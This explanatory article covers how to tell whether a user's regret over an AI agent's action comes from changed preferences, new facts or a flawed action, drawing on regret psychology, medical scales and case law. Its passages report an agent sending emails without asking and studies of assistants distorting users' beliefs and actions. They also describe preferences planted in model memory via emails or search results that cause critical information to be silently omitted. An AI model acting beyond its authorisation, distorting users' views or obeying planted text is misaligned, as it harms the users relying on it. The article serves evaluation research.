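# How to tell whether a user regrets an AI action because of changed preferences, new facts or a flaw in the action

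## Three reasons a user may regret what an AI did

An AI agent is a program that answers questions and also carries out tasks for a person, such as opening websites, filling in forms, paying for things and writing to other people. Agents are now consumer products. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* describes a rival from Meta that shops, makes travel plans and can link to the user's calendar.

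A user may regret what an AI agent did for three reasons. The user may now want something different, the user may have learned something that bears on the action, or the agent may have acted badly, given the user's requests and permissions and what the agent knew or should have found out. An evaluator judging how well the AI serves its users often sees only the complaint, which could come from any of these causes.

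Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to a work meeting. The agent finds a refundable ticket for 260 euros and a non-refundable one for 180, and buys the cheaper one. Later the user no longer wants the flight and wishes the agent had not bought that ticket. In version A, the employer has unexpectedly moved the meeting. In version B, the meeting stands, but the user has decided to stop flying. In version C, the trip clashes with another commitment, and the agent could have seen the likely clash in the user's calendar before it paid.

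Each of these users has lost 180 euros and might send the same angry sentence to customer support. But the agent did something wrong only in version C. In version A the user learned new facts, and in version B the user's preferences changed.

### Regret and disappointment

*Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* (Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues, 2021) reports that most psychologists define regret as an emotion of self-blame that arises from a comparison. People feel it when they realise or imagine that they would be better off now had they decided differently. Disappointment also arises from a comparison. According to *Once bitten, twice shy*, a regretful person compares what happened with what another choice would have brought, while a disappointed person compares it with what the same choice might have brought with better luck. A user who thinks "that should have been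 the refundable ticket" feels regret, while one who thinks "if only they hadn't moved the meeting" feels disappointment. In version A, one person could easily think both within a minute.

Regret and disappointment lead people to do different things. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) reviews a study in which people recalled an episode of intense regret or disappointment and rated it on nine-point scales. Those recalling regret felt more strongly that they should have known better (7.32 against 5.75), while those recalling disappointment felt more powerless (7.08 against 5.84). The paper also reviews a study of dissatisfied customers, in which disappointment led people to complain to the company and tell others about it, whereas regret led them to switch to another company. If the same holds for AI agents, complaints are a poor sample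 of regret, because some of the users who regret most will have left.

The psychologists' definition of regret includes self-blame, which makes it awkward to apply when an AI made the choice. In *Reconsidering the Relation between Regret and Responsibility*, Zeelenberg, van Dijk and Manstead (1998) had 60 Dutch students read about Alan, who moves from a course section that turns out to be terrific to a mediocre one. Half read that Alan had chosen to switch, and half that a computer had reassigned him. The students rated his regret at 7.23 out of 9 when he had chosen and 3.53 when the computer had. They rated his disappointment higher when the computer had chosen (7.43 against 6.10), and a general question about happiness showed no reliable difference. The students were guessing at a fictional person's feelings, and Alan never asked the computer to do anything, whereas a user who delegates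 a booking keeps some responsibility for it. Even so, a survey that asks users how much they regret an agent's purchase may get low ratings just because the users didn't make the purchase themselves.

Not everyone accepts that regret requires a free choice. Matarazzo and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 336 people, about a woman facing an important career decision. Participants expected her to feel strong regret after a bad outcome whether or not she chose freely, but after a good outcome only if circumstances had forced her choice. This may be relevant to AI agents that act without asking, though the woman in these scenarios still made the decision herself.

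An evaluator can avoid the dispute by treating regret as a judgment instead of a feeling. Under this definition, a user regrets an action if they would now rather the AI had not acted as it did. A user can hold that judgment calmly and without blaming anyone. The definition also leaves open whether the AI deserves blame, which the evaluator still has to determine.

### Wants, beliefs and luck

What a person chooses depends on what they want and on what they believe. Preferences are the wanting part: what the person wants and how much each thing matters to them, apart from what they take to be true. Someone who likes to save money and is nearly sure of travelling will pick the 180-euro ticket. The same person, on hearing that the meeting may well move, will pick the 260-euro one, and their preferences have not changed at all in between. In version B the preferences have moved. The user may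 believe exactly what they believed before about the meeting and the fares, and still no longer want to go by air. (If an article about emissions prompted the decision, a belief changed too, and the case is harder.)

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a study of how AI assistants can lead people astray. It gives the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince the person that the forest is degraded scrubland, which distorts a belief. It might press them into ranking economic need above nature, which distorts a value judgment. Or it might draft a public comment that fails to express their position, even though they see the facts correctly and still care about the forest. The paper uses these categories to classify the harms an assistant can do. None of them covers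 a change of mind that the user reached alone, which is the kind version B assumes.

Wants and beliefs together also determine whether a decision was good. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) treat the quality of a decision as depending on how probable each outcome was from the decision maker's point of view and how desirable each would be, not on what happened afterwards. A surgeon's reckless decision can still cure the patient, and a non-refundable ticket can be the right purchase even if the trip never takes place.

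People find this hard to apply. Baron and Hershey told 20 students about a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose physician decided on a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, though the physician faced the same odds in both cases. Psychologists call this tendency to judge a decision by its result outcome bias.

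Twenty students is a tiny sample, but larger studies have since found the same effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found it among 692 people online, even in those who said that outcomes should not count. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, found it in 2,058 US adults, and again when the same people answered some weeks later. All these participants were judging strangers' decisions, but a user who has just lost 180 euros is presumably no better at judging the purchase on its merits.

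A bad outcome can still be evidence of a bad decision. If someone judging a decision does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad outcome makes it somewhat more likely that there were warning signs, and Baron and Hershey accept this reasoning as sound. A lost fare is therefore a fair reason to check the agent's log. Once the log shows what information the agent had and how likely the trip looked, the loss is no longer additional evidence against the agent.

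Decision justification theory, which *Regret in Decision Making* introduces, divides regret into a part that comes from comparing outcomes and a part that comes from blaming oneself for a poor choice. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* (Gonçalves, 2021), a review of research on women who faced fertility decisions around cancer treatment, identifies the same two sources and adds that regret may change over time. A user can therefore regret a purchase entirely because of how things turned out, even if the AI chose well.

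### What each cause calls for

A flaw in the action calls for repairing the AI. In version C, the agent should have checked the calendar or asked the user before buying a ticket it could not return. The right repair depends on the kind of flaw, which may have little to do with the quality of the work. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, including writing and sending an email to a professor. For that task, the students rated the agent's success at 3.70 out of 5 and their wish that it ask before acting at 4.65. All 20 mentioned that it had sent the email without asking.

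Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*: the user regrets that the agent did more than they would have authorised, even if it did the job well. A preview before sending might prevent this regret, but better-written emails would not. It is unclear whether the agent really overstepped, because the task was to send the email, and one student admitted telling it to do so. Some students may not have realised they wanted a final check until they saw the email go. The researchers also inferred the regret from what students wrote about confusing, risky or frustrating moments, rather than measuring it directly.

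If the user's preferences have changed, the agent should update what it knows about the user. In version B, it should look for trains from now on, but it doesn't need to change how it compares fares. If the regret comes from a fact the agent could not have foreseen, the agent may not need to change anything. In version A, it should perhaps buy the same ticket again next month if it sees the same prices and has the same information.

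If developers treated all regret as error, their agent would learn to avoid anything a user might conceivably regret. It would buy the refundable fare every time and stop for confirmation at every step. Regret can affect people in a similar way. In an experiment that Zeelenberg and colleagues describe, players offered a stranger a share of a sum of money and then learned how much less the stranger would have accepted. Those who had offered 10 guilders too much made lower offers in the next round than those who had offered 2 guilders too much, although they believed they were now playing with someone else. Some of that may be sensible learning, but the difference disappeared statistically once the researchers accounted for the players' regret.

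Asking users for permission too often is also a problem, and companies already try to reduce it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its Dots agents have become less likely to ask for permission the user has already given, while still checking before important actions.

The opposite policy, excusing all regret as bad luck or a change of heart, would hide real faults. The agent would mistake version C for version A and go on ignoring calendars. Recording a change of heart that never happened also does harm. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports experiments in which a preference stored in an AI model's memory caused later answers to leave out critical information, usually without any cue to the user. The effect was largest when an outside text had planted the preference. For two of the models, a planted line in an email, search result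 or shared document raised the share of answers missing a critical item by 67 to 77 percentage points. But models also silently left out critical information when they had inferred the preference themselves. An agent that took version A to mean "this user no longer likes flying" would be making such an inference, and might stop offering flights to someone who still wants them.

### Mixed causes

The causes can occur together. The user in version C may have forgotten the calendar entry, so the clash is news to them even though the agent could have read the entry all along. New facts and a flaw are then both present, and it matters who the facts were new to. In another case, the clash clears up, but by then the user has given up flying. They no longer want the trip because they changed their mind, and they lost 180 euros because the agent missed a warning that should have led it to buy the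 refundable ticket. If either cause were absent, the user would probably not regret the purchase.

An action can be flawed without the flaw causing the user's regret. For example, an agent that never checks the calendar before booking might buy a ticket for a day that happens to be free. If the employer later moves a meeting to that day, the user will regret the ticket, even though a check would have found no conflict. Skipping the check was still careless, and the developers should fix it.

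A flawed action can also cause no regret, as when the clash clears up and the user flies happily on the cheap fare. Users may even approve of conduct that serves them badly. Sharma and colleagues examined feedback from users of the assistant Claude and found above-baseline thumbs-up rates for conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Elsewhere, they found people who had sent messages the AI drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers expect that they missed others, because someone who comes to regret following an AI's guidance may never return to the conversation to say so.

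## What to record before the action and how to collect regret afterwards

In version C, the agent is at fault if the clash was already in the calendar when the agent paid, but not if the user added it the next day. A month later the user may not remember which happened, so the agent or its developer has to record such facts before the action. The table lists six things to record, using the flight as the example.

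| What to write down | In the flight booking | What it helps to decide later |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction, in the user's own words | "Get me a cheap flight to the meeting on the 14th" | Whether the agent did what the user asked |
| The user's priorities, in order | Low price first, then the chance of a refund; no objection to flying | Whether the user's preferences have changed |
| What the user knew | The date, both fares, and that the cheaper ticket was non-refundable | Whether a fact was new to the user |
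| What the agent knew or could have looked up | The fare conditions; a linked calendar, and whether the agent opened it | Whether the agent missed something it should have found |
| The permission | Spend up to 200 euros without asking | Whether the agent overstepped, even if it chose well |
| The chance of a bad result | The agent puts the chance that the trip falls through at 10% | Whether the purchase was a reasonable gamble at the time |

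A ranking of the user's priorities doesn't show how much each one matters. Someone who puts price first might still pay 20 euros more for a ticket they can return, but not 80. One concrete choice, such as whether they would pay the extra 80 euros here, will be more useful later than the ranking. What the user knew is also hard to establish, because a log can prove that the word "non-refundable" was on the screen but not that the user read it. The log should include sources the agent could have opened but didn't, such as the user's calendar, with the date of any relevant entry, since the user may edit it afterwards. Written permissions would have settled whether OpenClaw overstepped when it sent the students' emails to a professor without a final check.

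An evaluator can use the agent's recorded chance of a bad result to check whether the action made sense on that estimate. Suppose the refundable ticket can be refunded in full and the user cares only about money. The cheap ticket costs 180 euros whether or not the trip goes ahead. The refundable one costs 260 if the trip goes ahead and nothing if it doesn't, so if the trip falls through with probability *p*, it costs 260 × (1 − *p*) on average. The two tickets cost the same when *p* is 80/260, or about 31%. Buying the cheap ticket therefore made sense if the agent recorded a 10% chance that the trip would fall through, but not if it recorded 40%. The estimate itself may be bad. If an agent puts the chance at 10% for several hundred trips and a third of them fall through, its estimates are too low, though no single booking could show this.

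Medical researchers already record patients' doubts at the time of a decision and their regret afterwards. Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016), in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, analysed 258 consultations with family doctors in Canada. Researchers taped each consultation and immediately afterwards gave the patient a questionnaire about the decision, including whether they felt uninformed, unsupported or unclear about their own values. They phoned two weeks later to ask about regret. Of the patients who scored high for these doubts, 22% reported moderate to strong regret, against 9% of the rest. A researcher with only the phone answers might have blamed the doctor's choice, even though some of these patients had been unsure from the start.

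### What the record costs

The agent can create most of the record as it works, without any effort from the user. It needs to ask only about the user's priorities and knowledge, and a developer could limit those questions to purchases that are expensive or hard to undo. Asking at every step would bring back the constant interruptions that companies are trying to reduce.

The log raises a privacy problem because regret may take months to arrive, and the data has to be kept until then. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations with its assistant Claude for only a limited period. To look back over a year, Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps for longer. Privacy rules also confined them to one conversation at a time, so they could not link a piece of advice to a user's later complaint about it. One compromise is to store the relevant fact instead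 of its source. For example, "Calendar showed a clash on the 14th, entry made on the 2nd" is enough to judge version C, so the rest of the calendar need not be kept.

Some preferences never get recorded. Few people who ask for a cheap flight will think to add that they hate landing after midnight, and they may not realize how much they mind until they see the ticket. If the record doesn't mention arrival times and the user later complains about one, an evaluator can't tell whether the preference is new or just went unmentioned.

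Asking people what they want can also change it. *Regret in Cancer-Related Decisions* (Connolly and Reb, 2005) describes an experiment in which Richard, van der Pligt and de Vries asked some people how they felt about unsafe sex and others how they would feel after having had it. The second group reported less risky behaviour over the next five months. In another experiment, Simonson got students to think about regret, which made them more likely to choose a name-brand product over a cheaper, unfamiliar one. So if an agent asks "how would you feel if the trip fell through?", the question alone may lead the user to choose the refundable ticket. Both experiments drew attention to feelings about a bad choice, and a plain question about priorities may have less effect. A developer could check by asking a random half of users the questions and comparing what the two halves buy.

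### Returns, cancellations and complaints

Developers can see returns and cancellations without asking users, but these don't reliably indicate regret. Someone who regrets a non-refundable 180-euro ticket has little to gain from cancelling it, so their regret might not show up in the data at all. Someone with a refundable ticket might cancel because a meeting moved, without regretting the booking.

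Medical studies disagree on how closely behaviour follows regret. *Regret on Choice of Colorectal Cancer Screening Modality* followed people for four years and found that those who regretted their choice of screening test kept up with screening less well. Liu, Ji and Hu (2023), in *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?*, found no such link among 136 people who had an injection to improve their voice. Sixteen of them later had surgery on the voice box, and only one of the 16 reported more than mild regret about the injection. The injected material lasts four to six months, so some of these patients may have expected to need more treatment. Similarly, a user who buys a second ticket may need another one without regretting the first.

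Complaints are more informative than cancellations because they include a reason. But that reason is the user's own account, which the hope of a refund may influence. Users who regret an action may also leave without complaining, like the dissatisfied customers who switched companies.

### The Decision Regret Scale

A survey can reach people who neither cancel nor complain. The usual one in medicine is the Decision Regret Scale, on which people rate how far they agree with five statements. *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* (Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues, 2003) tested it on four groups of patients facing different decisions.

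| Statement | What the answer may rest on |
|---|---|
| It was the right decision | How the choice looked at the time, or how it turned out |
| I regret the choice that was made | A feeling about the choice, whatever the reason |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | What the person knew then, or what they know now |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | The result |
| The decision was a wise one | The reasoning behind the choice, or how it turned out |

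Each answer runs from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The researcher subtracts 1, multiplies by 25, reverses the scores for the two negative statements and takes the average, which gives a score from 0 (no regret) to 100. Someone who answers "agree" to the three positive statements and "disagree" to the two negative ones scores 25. Becerra-Perez and colleagues call that mild regret, and they call anything from 30 up moderate to strong. Among their patients, 43% had no regret, 45% had mild regret and 12% had moderate to strong regret. Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off, so a figure such as "12% regret it" depends partly on which cut-off is used.

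None of the five statements concerns the cause of the regret, so the users in versions A, B and C could tick the same boxes. The statement about doing it over again comes closest to separating them, but users could answer it based on either what they knew then or what they know now. A user in version A would buy the same ticket again given only what they knew then, but would not buy it if they knew the meeting was going to move.

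A low regret score is also weak evidence that the decision was made well. In the Canadian study, trained coders used the recordings to rate how much each doctor involved the patient. About 11% of patients had moderate to strong regret whether the doctor's rating was above or below the midpoint of the group. Most of the doctors got low ratings, so the study may have had too few good consultations to show a difference.

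The wording of a regret survey also affects how much regret people report. In *Psychological distress does not predict decisional regret in patients undergoing spinal reconstruction*, 41% of 112 patients reported no regret on the five-item scale, but 63% reported none on a single question from another questionnaire. Part of that gap arises because patients score zero on the scale only if they give the most favourable answer to all five items. Liu and colleagues' patients had an average regret score of about 15 out of 100 on the statement about making the same choice again, and about 7 on the one that uses the word "regret". People may be more willing to say they would choose differently than to say they regret something. An evaluator who defines regret as a judgment should prefer the wording about choosing differently.

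The scale can still be useful for AI agents. *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* (Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues, 2022) reports that the scale works well for decisions in ordinary life, and the scale's phrase "the choice that was made" doesn't specify who made the choice. According to the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale* page, anyone may use it for free if they change nothing except to name the decision, so questions about the cause of the regret would have to come after the five statements.

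### Regretting the option, the process or the outcome

Connolly and Reb distinguish three things a patient may regret: the outcome ("my cancer has come back"), the option ("I chose the wrong treatment") and the process ("I decided in a hurry, without the facts"). A person can have one of these regrets without the others. Connolly and Reb borrow the example of a party-goer who drives home drunk and arrives safely. The driver can't regret the outcome, but may later be horrified at having decided to drive.

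Most surveys don't distinguish regret caused by changed preferences, new facts or a flaw in the action. In *The importance and complexity of regret in the measurement of 'good' decisions*, Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn (2011) reviewed 32 articles that had developed or used a measure of decision regret. They concluded that the existing instruments could not measure regret comprehensively.

Knowing what a user regrets helps an evaluator but doesn't settle the cause. We would expect outcome regret in version A, where the user is sorry about the 180 euros but doesn't object to the purchase. Option regret fits version B, where the user wishes the agent had booked a train, but it fits a badly chosen ticket equally well. Process regret ("it never looked at my calendar") is the best evidence of a flaw, but users can only regret a process they know about, and they don't see most of what agents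 do. A user in version C who doesn't realise that the agent could read the calendar will report outcome regret, just like the user in version A.

Process regret also depends on how well someone justifies the choice. In a study that Connolly and Reb describe, people expected more regret when a bad result followed an unusual choice, but not if they read that the decision had been careful and thorough. An agent that explains its purchases persuasively might therefore reduce its users' regret without making better purchases.

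A few researchers have tried more specific questions. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* describes a scale adapted for patients' relatives, with separate statements wishing that the patient had chosen another type of surgery, picked another surgeon or taken more time. Nobody has validated that version, but relatives, like an agent's users, are judging a choice that someone else made. *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy* used the five original statements separately for each part of the treatment. High regret was somewhat more common for the radiotherapy (39%) than for the accompanying drug treatment (33%). Questions about the flight could similarly be split into the decision to travel, the choice of flying over the train, and the type of fare.

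The *Regret and disappointment scale* (2008) does distinguish between causes, separating regret over one's choice from disappointment with how things turned out. Its items, listed in Wikipedia's *The Regret and Disappointment Scale*, include wishing one had chosen differently and wishing that events beyond one's control had gone differently. This works when people choose for themselves, but an agent's mistakes are also beyond the user's control, so an employer moving a meeting and an agent ignoring the calendar would fall into the same category. A survey about an agent therefore needs a separate item for what the agent did.

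### Searching conversations for regret

Developers can also look for regret in what users write to an AI. Sharma and colleagues did this with about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They first used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard plainly irrelevant conversations, such as technical work, which left 110,233. They then used a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate how far each remaining conversation might distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. If it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened.

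For actions, the researchers call this *actualized action distortion*. To identify it, the model needed evidence that the user had taken a specific action because of the AI's influence, and that they either expressed regret or resentment or recognised that the action did not reflect their own judgment or values. The user also had to link the action to the AI themselves, so "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" would count, but "I made a terrible decision last week" would not. Regret over code that didn't work did not count, nor did regret over a choice that the user had weighed up and made independently. In unclear cases the model had to answer "unknown".

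Under this rule, 0.018% of conversations contained actualized action distortion (95% confidence interval 0.016% to 0.021%), or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million. The rate for distorted beliefs was 0.048%, and the researchers detected no cases of distorted value judgments.

Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as a likely lower bound, because the method only finds regret expressed in the same conversation, and many users may never go back to say so. Others never realise that they acted against their own values. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the initial screening also discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

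False alarms could inflate the figure. Real cases are so rare that the researchers could check the regret classifier against only a handful. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many in so large a dataset. But the measured rate is so low that one false alarm in every 5,500 conversations would produce the entire result. The summaries of what users wrote ("I regretted it instantly") make it unlikely that most of the cases are spurious, so the lower bound is probably right. It is still less certain than the narrow confidence interval suggests.

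The rule also doesn't identify the cause of the regret. The email that backfired may have been badly written, or it may have reached someone who had just had terrible news. Or the user may have liked it when they sent it and changed their mind about the friendship since. Tying the regret to the AI establishes only that the AI had a part in the action, so an evaluator still needs the record to tell these cases apart. The 0.018% figure also doesn't estimate how often people regret what agents do, because it comes from conversations with an assistant, where users mostly acted on the advice themselves. A mistaken booking by an agent might well be excluded as a technical failure.

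User ratings are not a substitute. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, users gave the riskier ones a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The share of thumbs-up was also above the baseline where users had come to believe something false, but well below it where they showed signs of actualized action distortion. Users seem to mark a conversation down once they regret what it led to, but many rate it before that happens or never find out that anything was wrong. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

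About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A random sample would therefore contain many coding conversations and few of the riskier ones, so an evaluator would do better to draw extra cases from personal topics.

### Who never answers, and when to ask

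Liu and colleagues report a good response rate of 75% among eligible patients, but that is only 54% of the 253 people who had the injection. Before the survey, 51 had died, and the researchers excluded another 20 because of language, poor cognition or a disconnected phone number. Of the remaining 182, 136 answered. They resembled those who didn't answer in age, sex and the underlying cause of their voice problem, but that doesn't show that the two groups felt the same regret. Twenty of the 136 had moderate to strong regret. If none of the 46 who didn't answer felt that way, the rate among eligible patients was 11%, and if all of them did, it was 36%. An evaluator can calculate the same range for any survey of AI users, and should count users who closed their accounts among those who didn't answer.

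The timing of the survey also matters. In the studies of fertility decisions that Gonçalves reviews, researchers asked about regret anywhere from shortly after the decision to 11.6 years later. Three trials measured regret twice. The groups' average scores ranged from 13.9 to 24.4 out of 100 after four to six weeks, and from 12.9 to 49.1 after six to twelve months, so regret does not simply fade and may grow in some groups. Liu and colleagues found no link between regret and the time since the injection, but they asked each patient only once, at least eight months afterwards. In *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors*, 10.9% of 3,408 men still regretted their surgery an average of 16.5 years later.

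What people regret may also change over time. Connolly and Reb mention a finding by Gilovich and Medvec that people regret what they did more than what they failed to do in the short term, and that the reverse is true in the long term. If so, users surveyed early are more likely to regret a ticket the agent bought, while those surveyed late are more likely to regret one it didn't buy.

What users have learned by the time of the survey also affects how much regret they report. PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (2022) describes an experiment in which people hired one of two shortlisted candidates and then learned how able that person was. Those who did not also learn the rejected candidate's ability reported more regret, perhaps because they could imagine someone better. Similarly, a user who never hears that the alternative flight was cancelled may keep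 wishing for it.

Asking before the result is known removes some of these influences. *Regret on Choice of Colorectal Cancer Screening Modality* measured regret before people had their screening results, and inferred that the regret probably came from how they had decided. A survey sent between the booking and the trip would have the same advantage, but it would miss version C if the user hadn't yet noticed the clash.

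Sending the same person all of these surveys would be a mistake, because the questions can cause regret. *Unexpected outcomes of measuring decision regret* (2022) reports that, in a study of decisions about breast cancer surgery, being asked about regret led the patient to feel it. It is safer to divide users at random into three groups and ask one before the trip, one just after it and one some months later.

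## Asking users what they would have wanted had they known

Regret surveys rarely ask about causes, so an evaluator must ask about them. The obvious question is "Had you known this then, would you have wanted the action?" This is a *counterfactual question*, one about a situation that did not occur. In version A, "this" is the news that the employer has moved the meeting, and the user will almost certainly answer no.

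A "no" shows that the information mattered to the user, but not that the agent should have had it or that anybody could have. The user in version C will also say no when asked about the clash, even though the agent could have found that information in the calendar. An evaluator has to check the record to find out whether the agent could have had the information.

A "yes" is odder, because the user regrets the purchase but would have wanted it even with the information. The most likely explanation is that their preferences have changed since, as in version B. But the evaluator may also have asked about the wrong fact. Someone who regrets a flight because of a three-hour queue at the airport will still say yes to a question about the meeting. The user may also be answering inconsistently. One way to find out is to ask the user what has changed since the booking, before suggesting any answers.

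Users may unknowingly answer based on what they want now. Someone who has since given up flying may say they would never have wanted a flight, even though they asked for one at the time. An evaluator can test for this by asking about a fact that should make no difference, such as the departure gate number. If a user says that knowing the gate would have made them decline the ticket, their other answers probably reflect their current regret too. Memory for past wants is also unreliable and needs a separate correction.

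### When "this" includes the outcome

Suppose the agent adds cancellation insurance for 15 euros. The policy refunds the 180-euro fare if the trip falls through, which has a 10% chance of happening, so it pays out 18 euros on average and is worth buying. But nine in ten buyers will never claim. If asked "had you known that the trip would go ahead, would you have wanted the insurance?", they would sensibly say no. An evaluator who judged the agent by these answers would conclude that it was wrong nine times out of ten, even though the purchase was right every time. The evaluator would also approve of a reckless bet that happened to win.

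The user's "no" about the insurance explains their regret. They would like their 15 euros back because they have learned that the trip went ahead. But the answer doesn't show that buying the insurance was a mistake, because nobody could have known whether the trip would go ahead when the agent paid.

It therefore helps to ask the question twice, first about what happened and then about what someone could have found out beforehand. In version A, the evaluator would ask, "Would you still have wanted the action had you known that your employer would move the meeting?" and then, "Would you still have wanted it had you known that your employer moves about one meeting in ten?" A user who says no to the first and yes to the second had bad luck. A user who says no to both lacked information that was relevant to the decision, and the evaluator should check whether the agent could have supplied it.

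### The four judgments

The user's preferences and information may both have changed since the action. Combining their preferences then or now with what they knew then or know now gives four judgments about the same purchase. The table has a suggested wording for each.

| | Facts the user had then | Facts the user has now |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences the user had then | Observable before the action: "This ticket costs 180 euros and you can't get a refund. Shall I buy it?" | Hypothetical: "When you booked, you said a low price came first. Suppose you had also known that [fact]. Would you have wanted this ticket?" |
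| Preferences the user has now | Hypothetical: "Imagine booking that trip with what matters to you today, but knowing only [facts in the record]. Would you want this ticket?" | Observable afterwards: "With what you know and what matters to you today, would you still want the agent to have bought this ticket?" |

An evaluator can observe two of these judgments because the user holds them at some point. If the agent bought the ticket without asking, though, the evaluator has to infer the earlier one from the priorities in the record. The user has to imagine the other two because they never held them. For example, they never had their old preferences and their new information at the same time.

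These wordings are new, so a developer should test them before relying on them. The best people to test them on are users whose logs already prove the cause of their regret, such as an employer moving a meeting. If their answers don't match the logs, the wording needs work.

The flight example should produce these answers:

| Would the user want the ticket? | Version A: the meeting moved | Version B: the user gave up flying | Version C: the calendar showed a clash |
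|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences then, facts then | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preferences then, facts now | No | Yes | No |
| Preferences now, facts then | Yes | No | Yes |
| Preferences now, facts now | No | No | No |

The grid distinguishes version B, but versions A and C look the same in it. Asking about what somebody could have found out helps tell them apart. The user in version A would still have bought the ticket if they had known that one meeting in ten moves, but the user in version C would not have bought it if they had known about the calendar entry. We still have to check the record to see whether the agent could open that calendar.

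A "no" in the top row of this table would be more serious for the agent, because it is the only answer that suggests a flaw in the action by itself. For example, if the user had said "nothing that lands after midnight" and the agent had bought a ticket for a flight that did, the user would not have wanted it even with the preferences and facts they had at the time.

Sometimes the user answers both hypothetical questions the same way. Two "no" answers mean either change alone would have been enough to cause the regret, while two "yes" answers mean it took both. In either case, dividing the regret between the causes is a separate problem.

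The grid also doesn't settle which judgment should count. Petersen (2008) raises a similar difficulty for the philosopher Wayne Sumner's theory of welfare, which leaves it unclear whether a person's later assessment or their informed assessment has authority. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that a life should be judged by how you feel about it while you are leading it, not by how you would have felt about it had you never led it. That would favour using today's preferences to judge how well the user's life is going. But an agent can only act on the preferences a user has at the time, or on changes it has reason to expect. It seems fair to judge the purchase by the user's old preferences and to use their new ones when planning the next purchase.

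Evaluators should also avoid treating hypothetical answers as facts. *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research* (Shepherd, 2022) discusses studies that ask patients whether they would join an imaginary research project, then ask relatives to predict the answer. Relatives may predict wrongly in about a third of cases. But Shepherd points out that the patient's own answer is also a prediction, so the relatives are trying to match a guess. Shepherd adds that people construct preferences as they gain information, while their broader values are steadier. If so, there may be no settled fact about which ticket a user would have wanted with information they never had, though it may still be clear that they valued saving money.

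### Open answers, fixed choices and scales

An open question, such as "what would have changed your mind before the agent paid?", doesn't suggest a fact to the user. It can also reveal problems that the evaluator hadn't thought of. But if users don't mention a lapse, that is only weak evidence that there wasn't one, because they may not have noticed it.

Fixed choices make answers easier to compare, but users need more than yes and no. In *Wallace v Kam* (2013), a case about a surgeon who did not warn a patient of risks, the High Court of Australia says that a properly warned patient might have had the treatment anyway, refused it altogether, or put it off. The court's example of postponement is its earlier failure-to-warn case, *Chappel v Hart* (1998). If the only choices were yes and no, a patient who would have waited would have to answer "no", just like one who would never have had the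 operation. For the flight, the choices could be the same ticket, the refundable ticket, booking later, not travelling, and "I can't say", so that people who don't know don't have to guess.

A scale from "definitely not" to "definitely" shows how close the decision was, although two users may mean different things by "probably". It's more useful to get a number with a practical meaning, so the evaluator could ask "how likely would you have had to be to cancel the trip for you to want the refundable ticket?" For someone who cares only about money, the answer should be the break-even point of about 31%. At the agent's recorded estimate of 10%, a user who says 20% would still have wanted the cheap ticket, while one who says 5% would have wanted the refundable one, perhaps because they especially hate losing money. People who have just lost a fare may give a lower number than they would have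 before, so it's better to ask when they book.

An evaluator who uses all three formats should start with the open question, because the fixed choices and the scale both suggest possible answers.

### How courts treat the question

Courts have to answer the counterfactual question when a doctor fails to mention a risk, the patient agrees to treatment, and the risk comes true. The patient can usually win damages only if a warning would have changed what they did. The court considers a warning about the risk as it stood beforehand, such as "this could paralyse you", rather than "this will paralyse you".

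The leading American case is *Canterbury v Spence*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1972. A 19-year-old had an operation on his spine and afterwards suffered paralysis. He testified that the surgeon, Dr Spence, had not told him of any hazard. Spence testified that paralysis can be expected in 1% of such operations. The judges framed the question as "would the patient have decided differently had he known something he did not know?" They thought a patient's answer was hardly more than a guess, perhaps coloured by the injury, and that relying on it would expose doctors to the patient's hindsight and bitterness.

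Instead, the judges adopted an *objective test*, based on what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided if suitably informed of the risks. The patient's testimony still counts as evidence, but it shouldn't dominate. The judges did not say how the test came out for this patient, but sent the case back for a new trial, where a jury would also have to decide whether a 1% risk was large enough to mention.

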